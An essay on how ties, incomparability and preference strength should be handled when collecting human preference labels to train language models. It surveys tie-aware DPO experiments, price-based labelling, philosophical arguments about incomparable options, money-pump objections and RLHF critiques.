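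Dropping ties or splitting them before fitting Bradley–Terry scores can distort the scores, even if every tie really is a near-equality. The size of the distortion depends on which model is right. Suppose the true difference is 2. If Davidson is right, dropping the ties does no harm, because the remaining picks still have the Bradley–Terry odds. If Rao and Kupper are right, the remaining picks favour $i$ by more than twelve to one, and the fitted difference is about 2.5. Counting each tie as half a pick for each option makes the fitted difference too small, about 1.8 under Rao–Kupper and 1.3 under Davidson. OpenAI dropped ties for InstructGPT, and Christiano and colleagues split them for their robots.

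### Separating caution from judgement

A model with a threshold meets the psychophysicists' objection to "unsure" answers by keeping them and estimating each judge's caution.

The bold and cautious judges of weights show how. Their noise is normal, not logistic, but the reasoning is the same. The bold judge picks the heavier weight 62% of the time and the lighter 24%, so her average felt difference minus her threshold is 0.3, and the average plus the threshold is 0.7. The average is therefore 0.5 and the threshold 0.2. The same calculation for the cautious judge gives an average of 0.5 and a threshold of 1. The experimenter learns that the judges are equally sensitive, which forcing them to choose was meant to reveal, and also how cautious each one is.

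This works only if each judge's threshold stays constant. If a tired annotator presses "tie" to avoid reading long answers, her threshold rises with length, and the model will overestimate how close those answers are in quality. Estimating a separate threshold for each person also requires many judgments from each, while a single shared threshold ignores differences in how readily people call a tie.

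Allowing ties preserves convexity, which is another argument for binary picks. Under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, the losses for a win and for a tie are convex in the difference between the scores.

Tie labels also change how training adjusts a pair's scores. When two answers have equal scores, a forced label pushes the scores apart, while a tie label leaves them unchanged. When the scores differ by 2, a tie label pulls them closer together, with a strength of about 0.72 under the Rao–Kupper settings in the table and 0.29 under the Davidson settings.

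### What happened when developers trained on ties

Developers who use direct preference optimization (DPO) usually discard close pairs. In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Chen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose developers kept only pairs where annotators had marked the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". To test whether discarding close pairs wastes data, Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry in the DPO loss with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas. They set the parameters so that equally good answers tie half the time ($\nu=3$, and $\theta=2$ in the notation above).

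Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on translation. For each sentence in a Chinese–English test set, a language model wrote 32 translations, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored each one against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 clear and tied pairs, and a French–English set gave about 800 more. A third experiment used summaries of online posts, which people had compared without a tie option. The researchers trained a model on all the comparisons with ordinary DPO, then labeled the pair with the smallest reward margin for each post a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties.

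Adding the tied pairs, with the slightly higher-scoring answer in each marked as the winner, made ordinary DPO perform worse, which supports the developers who discard such pairs. The drop disappeared with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss. Models trained on the tied pairs with either loss translated and summarized as well as ordinary DPO models trained on clear pairs alone, but no better, and they stayed closer to the original model.

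The theory predicts less drift. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO model changes the relative probability of two answers by a factor of $(\gamma/(1-\gamma))^{1/\beta}$, where $\gamma$ is the true chance that a judge prefers the first and $\beta$ is the penalty for drift. If $\gamma$ is one half, the factor is one, so training should leave the relative probability unchanged.

They also checked how the trained models scored new translation pairs, half of them tied.

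| Training (lowest drift penalty) | Reward margin on tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Ties recognised | Clear preferences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 33% | 87% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties added | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 62% | 72% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, ties added | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 72% | 75% |

The percentages show how often the Rao–Kupper rule, applied to each model's margins, labeled a pair correctly. The first row shows the problem with discarding ties. A model trained without close pairs still ranks them when it is given them, often by an enormous margin. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Chen and colleagues used only pairs with the widest and narrowest gaps and left out the moderate differences, which are hardest to classify.

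Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) also use a Rao–Kupper loss in *TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization). They took their training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They counted two answers as tied if their weighted scores were identical, which was true of 17% of pairs. They then trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, two openly available language models, on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties.

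The new loss usually beat ordinary DPO, but the ties may not be the reason. On MT Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten, Mistral scored 6.74 with the new loss and no ties, against 6.46 with DPO. With 30% ties, the scores fell to 6.24 and 6.14 respectively. Without ties, the new loss is just DPO with a constant margin, similar to the margins Meta used for Llama 2 except that every pair gets the same one. For Mistral, then, the margin seems to have helped more than the ties did. Llama 3 did best with 20% ties, scoring 6.91 against 6.74 with none. All the training sets were the same size, so each tie replaced a clear preference. Mistral's decline therefore suggests that a tie can be worth less than a clear preference when both cost the same to collect, but it doesn't show that adding ties to a full set of preferences would hurt.

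Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors themselves marked the ties. These figures are the share of clear preferences in a test set that the trained model ranked correctly.

| Loss | No ties in training | 17% ties in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| Tie-aware, $\alpha=0.1$ | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Tie-aware, $\alpha=0.2$ | 77.0% | 77.9% |
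| Tie-aware, $\alpha=0.5$ | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| Tie-aware, $\alpha=0.8$ | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Human ties helped at the three lower thresholds, by between 0.3 and 1.7 points. On 1,500 test pairs, the number Guo and colleagues used for UltraFeedback, the standard error of one such figure is about a point, so the gains are suggestive at best. At the best-performing threshold, $\alpha=0.1$, even two answers with identical scores should tie only 5% of the time, so no scores could produce the 17% tie rate in the data. The tie-aware loss at that threshold is therefore not measuring how small a difference people can see.

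*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) makes the largest claims. Its framework lets annotators stay silent when they cannot reliably tell two answers apart, treats silence as a tie, and sorts the tied pairs into "both good" and "both bad", which training can then treat differently. The paper reports that small language models allowed to stay silent gave better supervision than large models or human experts who had to choose. If this result holds up, it weakens the economic case for forcing a choice, because cheap annotators who abstain when unsure would be worth more than expensive ones who guess. Developers could also apply the framework to existing datasets, since it looks for ties without new labelling.

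### Where the ties came from

In most of these experiments, nobody said that two options were equal.

| Experiment | What counted as a tie |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | The two translations with the closest BLEURT scores |
| Chen and colleagues, summaries | The pair with the smallest margin under a trained model |
| Guo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Two answers with the same weighted score from GPT-4 |
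| Guo and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | A visitor's vote for a tie |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | An annotator's silence |

A tie inferred from scores depends on a scoring rule that fixes in advance how much each quality counts, so the total hides any conflict between qualities. For example, a program that gives accuracy 62.5% of the weight scores both diabetes answers, A and B, at 5.5 and records a tie, but the judge who read them would not have called them tied. Experiments on inferred ties can show that a training method works well on pairs with equal scores, but they provide little evidence about what people mean when they decline to choose.

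Votes and silences come closer to a person's own judgement, but they need interpreting too. *When Labelers Stay Silent* attributes silence to a difference in quality that is too small for the annotator to detect. But the diabetes judge would stay silent over A and B even though she can see large differences between them. The framework would correctly label the pair "both good" but wrongly treat it as a tie.

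### Why the strength of a preference might matter

Thresholds extend easily to graded answers. A second, larger threshold separates "slightly better" from "much better", and a third adds another grade. Meta's figures for Llama 2 suggest that annotators use such grades sensibly, since its reward models matched their choices far more often on "significantly better" pairs than on "unsure" ones.

Another argument for grades, made by Whitfill and Slocum (2025) in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, is that picks are the wrong kind of data for choosing between whole models, however many a developer collects. Suppose two models differ on two prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous insulin dose on one prompt, and the second corrects a spelling mistake on the other. Annotators prefer the corrected answer each time, so each model has one win. A developer who cares mainly about safety should choose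 the first model, and one who cares mainly about spelling, perhaps for a children's writing tutor, might choose the second. Both developers would pick the same answer on each prompt, so their picks would not show that their priorities differ.

An algorithm given only which answer is better on each prompt must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. This is essentially the proof of their impossibility theorem, which states that no such algorithm can find the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

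The theorem assumes that there is a single preference to satisfy, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's, so it does not account for disagreement among annotators. This preference ranks whole models and is complete, transitive and continuous. It also satisfies independence, which means that mixing each of two models with a third in the same proportion does not change which is better. Under these assumptions, a model's value is the sum of the rewards for each answer, weighted by how likely the model is to give that answer. A pick between two answers shows which has the higher reward, but not how much higher.

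A defender of forced choice can object that picks are noisy and that how often people pick an answer shows how much better it is, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Defenders have no good answer to Whitfill and Slocum's reply that frequencies measure how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters. Nearly everyone will pick an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, or one with a dangerous dose corrected, over the uncorrected version, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two corrections about the same value.

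Training improves responses to some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation pairs through a DPO run and found that the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs ended higher than it began. A tie button would not help the algorithm decide which prompts to sacrifice, because on each prompt one response is better than the other. Ordinary grades help only partly, because an improvement rated 5 is not necessarily worth five improvements rated 1.

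### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose showing an annotator two answers and asking the most she would pay to get the better one. Training then fits rewards whose differences match the stated amounts. They prove that, with enough data, this method finds the most preferred model if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

They collected more than 25,000 such labels from five people, using conversations from Anthropic's assistant data and Chatbot Arena. The dollar amounts were hypothetical, and some labels instead measured improvement against a reference improvement set at 1. The labelers reported that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per comparison. On a small shared set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

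In the most direct test, labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured a model they liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on picks. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Labelers preferred the model favoured by prices in 32 of these and the model favoured by picks in 4, and were indifferent in the other 12. This is good evidence that the stated amounts carry information that picks lack.

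The results from full training runs are more modest. With simulated labels from a reward model, price-based training earned about 50% more reward than DPO, but the simulated strengths lacked the noise of human ones. With the human labels, the two methods ranked held-out answers correctly about equally often, 51.6% of the time for price-based training and 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each pair by its stated price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, 66.7% to 55.6%. That pattern fits the theory, since training that gives more weight to important differences should make the model somewhat less accurate on unimportant ones. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

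One of their arguments against Bradley–Terry is weaker. They observe that the stated amounts, pooled over all pairs, do not follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise around each pair's difference, and does not assume any particular distribution of the differences across pairs.

We can also learn how strong a preference is without using money. *Comparing Comparisons* proposes showing people two pairs, asking which pair is easier to compare, and then asking for a preference within that pair. People don't have to invent a number, but the method measures how easy a difference is to see, so it might again give the spelling mistake and the insulin dose similar results.

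### One scale

Ties and prices both require a single scale, and the diabetes judge does not have one. If A and B tied on a single scale, she would have to prefer A+, the slightly improved A, to B, but the small-improvement test shows that she does not. Drago and colleagues make the general point that a model with one utility can represent indifference but not incomparability.

Asking for prices has the same problem. Suppose she would pay 60 cents to get A+ instead of A but can't rank B against either, so she writes zero for both comparisons with B. No three rewards fit all her answers. The closest fit places A+ only 40 cents above A, with B halfway between them, so it undervalues a correction she was sure about because she couldn't rank B.

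A threshold offers a partial escape. If B lies halfway between A and A+, it may be close enough to each to tie with both, even though A+ is far enough above A to win. One more correction closes this route. Suppose someone rewrites a clumsy phrase in B to make B+, raising its kindness from 8 to 8.5. The judge prefers B+ to B, but her range of weights still leaves her unable to rank either version of B against either version of A. Leaving noise aside, a threshold model requires A+ to exceed A by more than $\alpha$, and B+ to exceed B by more than $\alpha$. Adding the two gaps and regrouping gives

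$$(s_{A+}-s_B)+(s_{B+}-s_A)>2\alpha,$$

so at least one of the differences in brackets must be greater than $\alpha$. She must therefore prefer A+ to B or B+ to A, however large the threshold, and she prefers neither.

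## The case for allowing people to call options incomparable

The diabetes judge could not honestly choose "equal", just as she could not honestly choose A or B. People who want to let her call the two incomparable treat that as a judgement like any other, which can be consistent or inconsistent with her other answers. Economists began working out the consequences of such judgements in the 1960s.

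### Utility without completeness

Standard utility theory rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences over gambles, such as an even chance of getting answer A or answer B. If a person's preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, a utility function can assign each outcome a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

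Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness, the assumption that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate or even a convenient idealization. The economist and mathematician Robert Aumann objected more strongly. He thought people broke all the axioms in practice, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people should choose.

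Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt the theory without it. A single utility function can still fit incomplete preferences, but only in what *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) calls a weak sense. If she prefers one option to another, it has the higher utility, but an option can have the higher utility without her preferring it. (In a correction two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.)

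For the judge, such a function must score A+ above A. If A scores 5 and A+ scores 6, B could score 4.5, 5.5 or 6.5, and any of these would fit her preferences. A reward model is at best a function of this kind, so its scores can fit all her preferences but can't show which pairs she left unranked.

Several utility functions together can record what a single one cannot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the idea without developing it, and Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, worked it out in general form. The rule is that the functions must all agree. With $\mathcal{U}$ as the set of functions,

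$$x \succeq y \iff u(x)\ge u(y)\ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The judge thinks accuracy should get between 50% and 70% of the weight, so we can assign her one function for each end of that range. B+ is B with the clumsy phrase rewritten.

| Answer | Accuracy, kindness | Utility with accuracy at 50% | Utility with accuracy at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| A+ | 8, 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
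| B | 4, 8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| B+ | 4, 8.5 | 6.25 | 5.35 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and B+ above B, so she does too. They rank every pairing of a version of A with a version of B differently, so she leaves all four of those pairs unranked. No threshold on a single scale could produce this pattern. Two functions are enough because every weight between 50% and 70% gives a mixture of these two utilities, so any pair that both functions rank the same way is ranked that way across the whole range.

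An "incomparable" label therefore carries information. If she prefers B to A, all her weights for accuracy are below 62.5%. If she cannot rank them, some of her weights fall on each side of 62.5%. If she cannot rank A+ against B either, some also fall on each side of about 56%. Together, the two labels show that her range covers at least about 56% to 62.5%. A pick or a tie would not show that she had a range.

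The functions also rank gambles. An even chance of A or B averages 5.5 on both functions, while A+ scores 5.5 on one and 6.5 on the other. She should therefore prefer getting A+ for certain to a coin toss between A and B, even though she cannot rank A+ against B. If a developer planned to send A half the time and B half the time, always sending A+ would be better by her own preferences.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main theorem for gambles in 2004. McCarthy and colleagues state it as follows: a set of utility functions represents the preferences whenever they satisfy independence and a strong form of continuity. They also show that a weaker, more familiar form of continuity is not always enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. It is enough when the number of outcomes is finite, so for a fixed set of chatbot replies the theory requires only the usual axioms without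 completeness.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) points out that some decision makers really consist of several agents, each with a utility function. Flanigan and Si similarly describe one person with several priorities. But unanimity is a demanding rule, because each function we add can leave more pairs unranked but never fewer. If the judge could not rule out any weight from 0% to 100%, she would rank two answers only when one Pareto dominated the other, and a developer would learn very little from her labels about how to trade the criteria against each other.

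### The small-improvement argument

A set of utility functions can describe gaps in a person's ranking, but it is no evidence that anyone has them. The best-known argument that people do comes from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it does not seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the general form of the argument, which the philosopher Ruth Chang set out:

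1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The first premise rules out either option being better than the other. The second and third form the small-improvement test, which rules out the options being equal. Others noticed this before philosophers did. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce presented a version about preferences that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

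Without the improvement, nobody could tell a gap from a tie. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), considers someone with complete preferences and replaces each of her ties with a gap. Unless there are further rules about rational choice, she would be no easier to exploit than before, and the two sets of preferences would be equivalent in practice. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok have also proposed a way to tell gaps from ties using choices alone.

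### Why A and B might resist ranking

Raz takes the conclusion at face value and says that the options are incomparable. The best support for his reading is that the judge does not seem to be missing any fact about the answers that would settle the matter. She has read and understood both, and correcting a real error in one of them has not changed her judgment.

Raz adds that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks they can feel this without believing that companionship is worth more than money, because part of being a companion is not treating the two as comparable. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person follows. Even if Chang is right, an annotator who follows such a convention could not answer a forced question about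 money and companionship without giving up her own view.

Chang accepts the four steps but denies that the options are incomparable. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that calling them equally creative seems wrong, but we can still compare their creativity.

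Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. It uses a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable to the second-to-last sculptor, and so on back to Michelangelo.

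We can build the same chain by lowering A's accuracy a little at a time until B is clearly better. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this chain resembles the puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap", so that many harmless-looking steps lead to a false conclusion. The judge's utility functions illustrate this worry. They stop agreeing at an accuracy of about 6.1, and no single step near that point would feel important.

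Even if the chaining argument fails, parity has a useful interpretation. On an account that Wlodek Rabinowicz developed from a suggestion by Joshua Gert, one option is better than another if preferring it is rationally required, and two are on a par if preferring either is rationally permissible. Two annotators who confidently pick different diabetes answers could then both be right, and a developer would be wrong to treat one annotator's choice as a noisy measurement of the other's.

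John Broome, another philosopher, thinks the problem is that the word "better" is vague. His approach is to hold B fixed and vary A's accuracy from 5 to 10. B is better at the low end and A is better at the high end, but in between we cannot say which is better. Raz thinks that in this middle zone it is false that A is better and false that B is better, whereas Broome thinks both claims are neither true nor false, like "he is bald" said of a man who has lost half his hair.

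Broome's main argument uses his collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. If Raz's zone had blurred edges, as we would expect with a word like "better", then near the upper edge it would be false that B is better but not quite false that A is. The principle would then make A better, so the edge would be sharp after all. Broome concludes that Raz's zone cannot exist if "better" is vague, but several philosophers have found counterexamples to the principle. A simpler argument for his reading has held up better. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we do not need a new relation as well.

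The judge's two utility functions fit Broome's account as easily as Raz's, so we can't use them to decide which philosopher is right. On Broome's account, each weight for accuracy is one way of making "better" precise, and the judge ranks a pair only if all of them give the same result.

Donald Regan would say that the judge does not know how the options rank. In his view, if two items are specified well enough for the question of their value to make sense, either one is better or they are exactly equal. People do often find a ranking after more thought, and they cannot always tell beforehand whether they will. Suppose the judge's weight for accuracy is really 60%, though she can't yet narrow it down. A+, B and A would then score 6.0, 5.6 and 5.4, which is a complete ranking. She would still give every answer the small-improvement argument relies on, but its first premise would be false and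 she would have no way of noticing.

So the test cannot prove that no ranking exists. But Regan's view is more convincing about value than about preference. One answer may in fact be better for the man with diabetes even if nobody has discovered which, but it is harder to see what would make 60% the judge's real weight if no amount of reflection led her to it.

The judge should not have to report a tie, because she has no grounds for one on any of these readings. A developer can accept this without settling the dispute, but the right response to her label depends on which reading is correct. More time or an expert might resolve ignorance, and a more exact instruction might resolve vagueness. If the answers are incomparable or on a par, none of these would help, and either answer would be acceptable.

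### Asking for one overall judgement

Defenders of forced choice can accept that accuracy and kindness have no common scale and still deny that the answers are incomparable. The word "incommensurable" goes back to the Greek discovery that the side and diagonal of a square are not whole-number multiples of any common unit, yet the diagonal is clearly longer. Similarly, a judge can tell that a very accurate and fairly kind answer beats one that is barely accurate and slightly kinder, even if the judge can't say by how much.

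She may not even need a consistent rate of exchange between accuracy and kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which two values have no general rate of exchange, but each particular conflict between them still has a right answer. An annotator who judged this way would have complete preferences and could answer every question honestly. Her picks might not fit any fixed weights for accuracy and kindness, but only because fixed weights are the wrong model of her preferences.

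Defenders of forced choice therefore propose asking for one overall judgement instead of letting judges call the answers incomparable. A comparison is always with respect to something, and some philosophers think it makes no sense otherwise. A judge asked "Which answer is better?" has to guess what that something is. She may hesitate less if she is asked "Which answer would help this man more in his first week?", because that question specifies it.

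An annotator can also have complete preferences without having ranked every pair of possible answers in advance, which nobody has done. She only needs a reliable way to rank any pair when asked. Gustafsson compares a person to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing the sum of every pair of numbers.

This is a good argument against adding an "incomparable" button merely because two qualities conflict. Most conflicts between accuracy and kindness are probably easy to resolve, and annotators would waste labels if they pressed the button whenever they noticed one. But the argument doesn't apply to a judge who has already tried to compare the options overall and couldn't. The premises of the small-improvement argument are all about which option is better overall, and she denies that A+ is better than B in that sense. If asked again, she will either give the same answer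 or make a pick she wouldn't stand by. It would be better to tell annotators to try the overall judgement first and press the button only if they can't make one.

### Choosing without a full ranking

Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, began in the 1960s to develop ELECTRE, a family of methods for decisions with several criteria. These methods test whether there is a good enough case for saying that one option is at least as good as another, rather than giving each option a total score. When the case is good enough, Roy says that the first option outranks the second. In a simple version, the criteria on which the first option does at least as well must carry a large enough share of the weight, and it must not do too badly on any other criterion.

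Suppose accuracy carries 60% of the weight and kindness 40%, the required share is 60%, and a deficit of more than 4 points on either criterion acts as a veto.

| Claim | Weight in favour | Largest deficit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ is at least as good as A | 100% | 0 | Holds |
| A is at least as good as A+ | 40% | 1 | Fails |
| A+ is at least as good as B | 60% | 5 | Fails, by veto |
| B is at least as good as A+ | 40% | 4 | Fails |

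A+ is better than A because A+ is at least as good as A, but A is not at least as good as A+. Neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other, so they are incomparable, and so are A and B. The weights work like votes and don't set trade-offs between criteria, so extra accuracy cannot override the veto.

Roy's later methods also disregard differences that are too small to matter. If the threshold is half a point, answers that score (7, 3) and (6.8, 3.3) tie, because each counts as at least as good as the other on both criteria. If the differences are large and favor different answers, the answers are incomparable.

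The result depends on the weights, the required share and the veto, which somebody has to choose. For example, if the veto required a deficit of more than 6 points, A+ would outrank B. The incomparability also comes from an analyst's calculation, so it may not match what a person would say after reading the answers.

Whatever the method, a chatbot still has to send an answer. The economist Amartya Sen separates two standards for a justified choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Among A, A+ and B, no option is optimal, because A+ is better than A, and neither A+ nor B is at least as good as the other. But A+ and B are both maximal, so the chatbot may send either of them, but not A. A developer can therefore leave a pair unranked and still learn which answers to rule out. This weakens the argument that forcing people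 to choose is justified because a chatbot has to answer.

Some philosophers think Sen's standard is too permissive. Chang holds that a choice is rational because of some fact about how the options compare, so no choice between truly incomparable options could be justified. She uses parity to explain how choices between options that seem incomparable can still be justified. Nien-hê Hsieh replies that people who share Chang's view about comparisons have no reason to reject Sen's standard.

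Isaac Levi proposes a stricter rule, which allows an option only if it is best on at least one relevant consideration. Consider a compromise answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 6.5 for kindness. Its utilities on the judge's two functions are 5.75 and 5.45, and neither A+ nor B beats it on both, so it is maximal. But Levi's rule excludes it because A+ is more accurate and B is kinder. No weight for accuracy ranks it first among the three. A set of "incomparable" labels does not settle the practical question of whether a chatbot should send a middling answer to the man with diabetes.

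### The money pump

Critics argue that incomplete preferences expose a person to needless losses. Suppose the judge runs a clinic that hands out leaflet A+. A supplier tells her that he will make her two offers.

| Offer | What she has | What she could swap it for | Does she prefer what she has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | No |
| Second | B | A | No |

Her preferences allow her to accept both. If she does, she hands out A, with its wrong interval between blood tests, when she could have kept A+ by doing nothing. She is worse off on both of her utility functions. A judge who gave accuracy exactly 60% of the weight would have refused the first offer, because A+ scores 6.0 under that weighting and B only 5.6. Philosophers call the scheme a money pump because the supplier could now charge her a small fee to change A back into A+ and start again.

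Gustafsson admits that this version is weak. She could just as well turn down the second offer, and the supplier would have swapped one leaflet for another and gained nothing. He also thinks she should refuse the first offer, because accepting it might leave her with something worse than A+ and cannot get her anything she prefers. But he then designs a scheme that exploits this caution. Suppose she would still find A+ and B incomparable after paying a dollar or two in fees, and the supplier describes four offers in advance.

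| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | A+, less $1 | Second offer |
| Second | A+, less $2 | Third offer |
| Third | B | Fourth offer |
| Fourth | B, less $1 | She keeps A+ |

She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse, because she cannot rank B less a dollar against A+. At the third, refusing might leave her with B less a dollar instead of B, and could not get her anything better than B, so out of caution she would accept. At the second, she is therefore choosing between A+ less $2 and B, and might take either. At the first, refusing might cost her $2 instead of $1, and again could not get her anything better. So she accepts, and pays a dollar for a leaflet she could have kept for nothing.

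Gustafsson thinks that if a set of preferences would force someone into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation. So it does not matter to him that no clinic will ever meet this supplier.

*There are no coherence theorems* is an essay for AI safety researchers who had used such arguments to predict how advanced systems will behave. It offers a simple solution, in which the judge can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, she refuses to swap B for A. She loses nothing by refusing, because she did not prefer A to B.

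The policy also protects her from the longer scheme. If she turns down B at the third offer, she will not accept B less a dollar at the fourth, so she can safely refuse the third. If she turns down the first offer, she will not accept the second, which is the same leaflet for a dollar more. She can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that she will end up with either A+ or B and pay nothing.

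The essay also proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows the offers in advance, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the policy now forbids Y because it is worse than X. Taking Z would go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, and she would not have turned down X for a choice between two worse options.

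A more obvious policy, refusing every swap unless she prefers the new option, does not work as well. Suppose she starts with A, and the supplier offers her B and would then give her A+ for B. She does not rank B against A or A+, so she refuses the first swap and keeps A, even though the two swaps would have brought her A+, which she prefers to A.

Gustafsson objects that policies of this kind make the judge's choice depend on the past. When the supplier offers her A for B, she no longer has A+, so he considers it a sunk cost and thinks only the options still open to her should count. His argument for completeness depends on this principle, which is not obviously a requirement of reason. The judge takes A+ into account because she wants to avoid a result she could have foreseen, which is a different motive from continuing to spend on something because she has already spent money on it.

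Another objection is that someone who always refuses A once she has B behaves exactly as if she preferred B to A, so the policy fills the gap in her preferences. But she refuses A only after giving up A+. If she were offered a fresh choice between A and B, she would still be undecided.

Annotators do not trade leaflets, but their forced labels can record the same swaps as the supplier's first scheme. An annotator who prefers A+ to A but decides the other pairs by coin toss may pick B over A+ and then A over B, which creates a cycle. She could avoid it by remembering that she gave up A+ for B and refusing to pick A. That policy would not help if the pairs came in the opposite order or went to different annotators. If she could call B incomparable to both A+ and A, she would record only A+ over A, and there would be no cycle.

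## Critiques from AI alignment research

An "incomparable" button would not satisfy most critics in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Some think annotators have to answer the wrong kind of question. Others object to giving each AI response a single score, or to merging the judgements of people who disagree. A single paper often makes several of these complaints, although they call for different fixes.

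### What a comparison leaves out

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the longest list of critiques, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They count the limits of feedback formats as fundamental because they think every format trades richness against efficiency.

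The main complaint about binary comparisons is that a choice does not show how strong the preference behind it is. Suppose an evaluator always values action A at 1. She values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% she overlooks what is good about it and values it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.4 above B. Training then favours A because it wins more often, even though B's average value is 4, compared with 1 for A, with the overlooked cases counted as zero.

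Neither a tie button nor an "incomparable" button would help here, because the evaluator has a definite preference every time. She would need a way to say how strong that preference is, which Whitfill and Slocum's prices provide.

Casper and colleagues also find fault with every alternative to picks, so a developer could accept the example of A and B and still conclude that picks are the least bad option. Numerical ratings take more effort than comparisons, vary between people, and depend on the order in which people see the examples. Grades from "very bad" to "very good" are easier to collect, but when common assumptions fail, a model can learn the reverse of the true ranking from them. Corrections require skill, and free text is hard to turn into rewards.

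Another of the survey's warnings is closer to forced choice. When people classify examples from a fixed list that lacks the label they need, they choose another label, which the learning algorithm then misinterprets. The survey calls this choice set misspecification and discusses it only for classification. Its account of comparisons does not mention incomparable options, so applying the warning to a two-button screen requires a small inference. The screen has no button for the diabetes judge's view, and the reward model treats whichever button she presses as evidence that one answer is better.

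Casper and colleagues propose several remedies, including ratings on more than one objective and feedback on parts of an answer, though they admit that finer feedback costs more. They also want developers to disclose what type of feedback they collected and how they modelled disagreement, for instance as noise. Disclosure would take little effort, and outsiders would at least learn whether a recorded preference came from someone who could have declined to state one.

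### The format as a design choice

Developers usually inherit the pairwise format instead of choosing it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose the format deliberately. The paper grew out of a Berkeley workshop on social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

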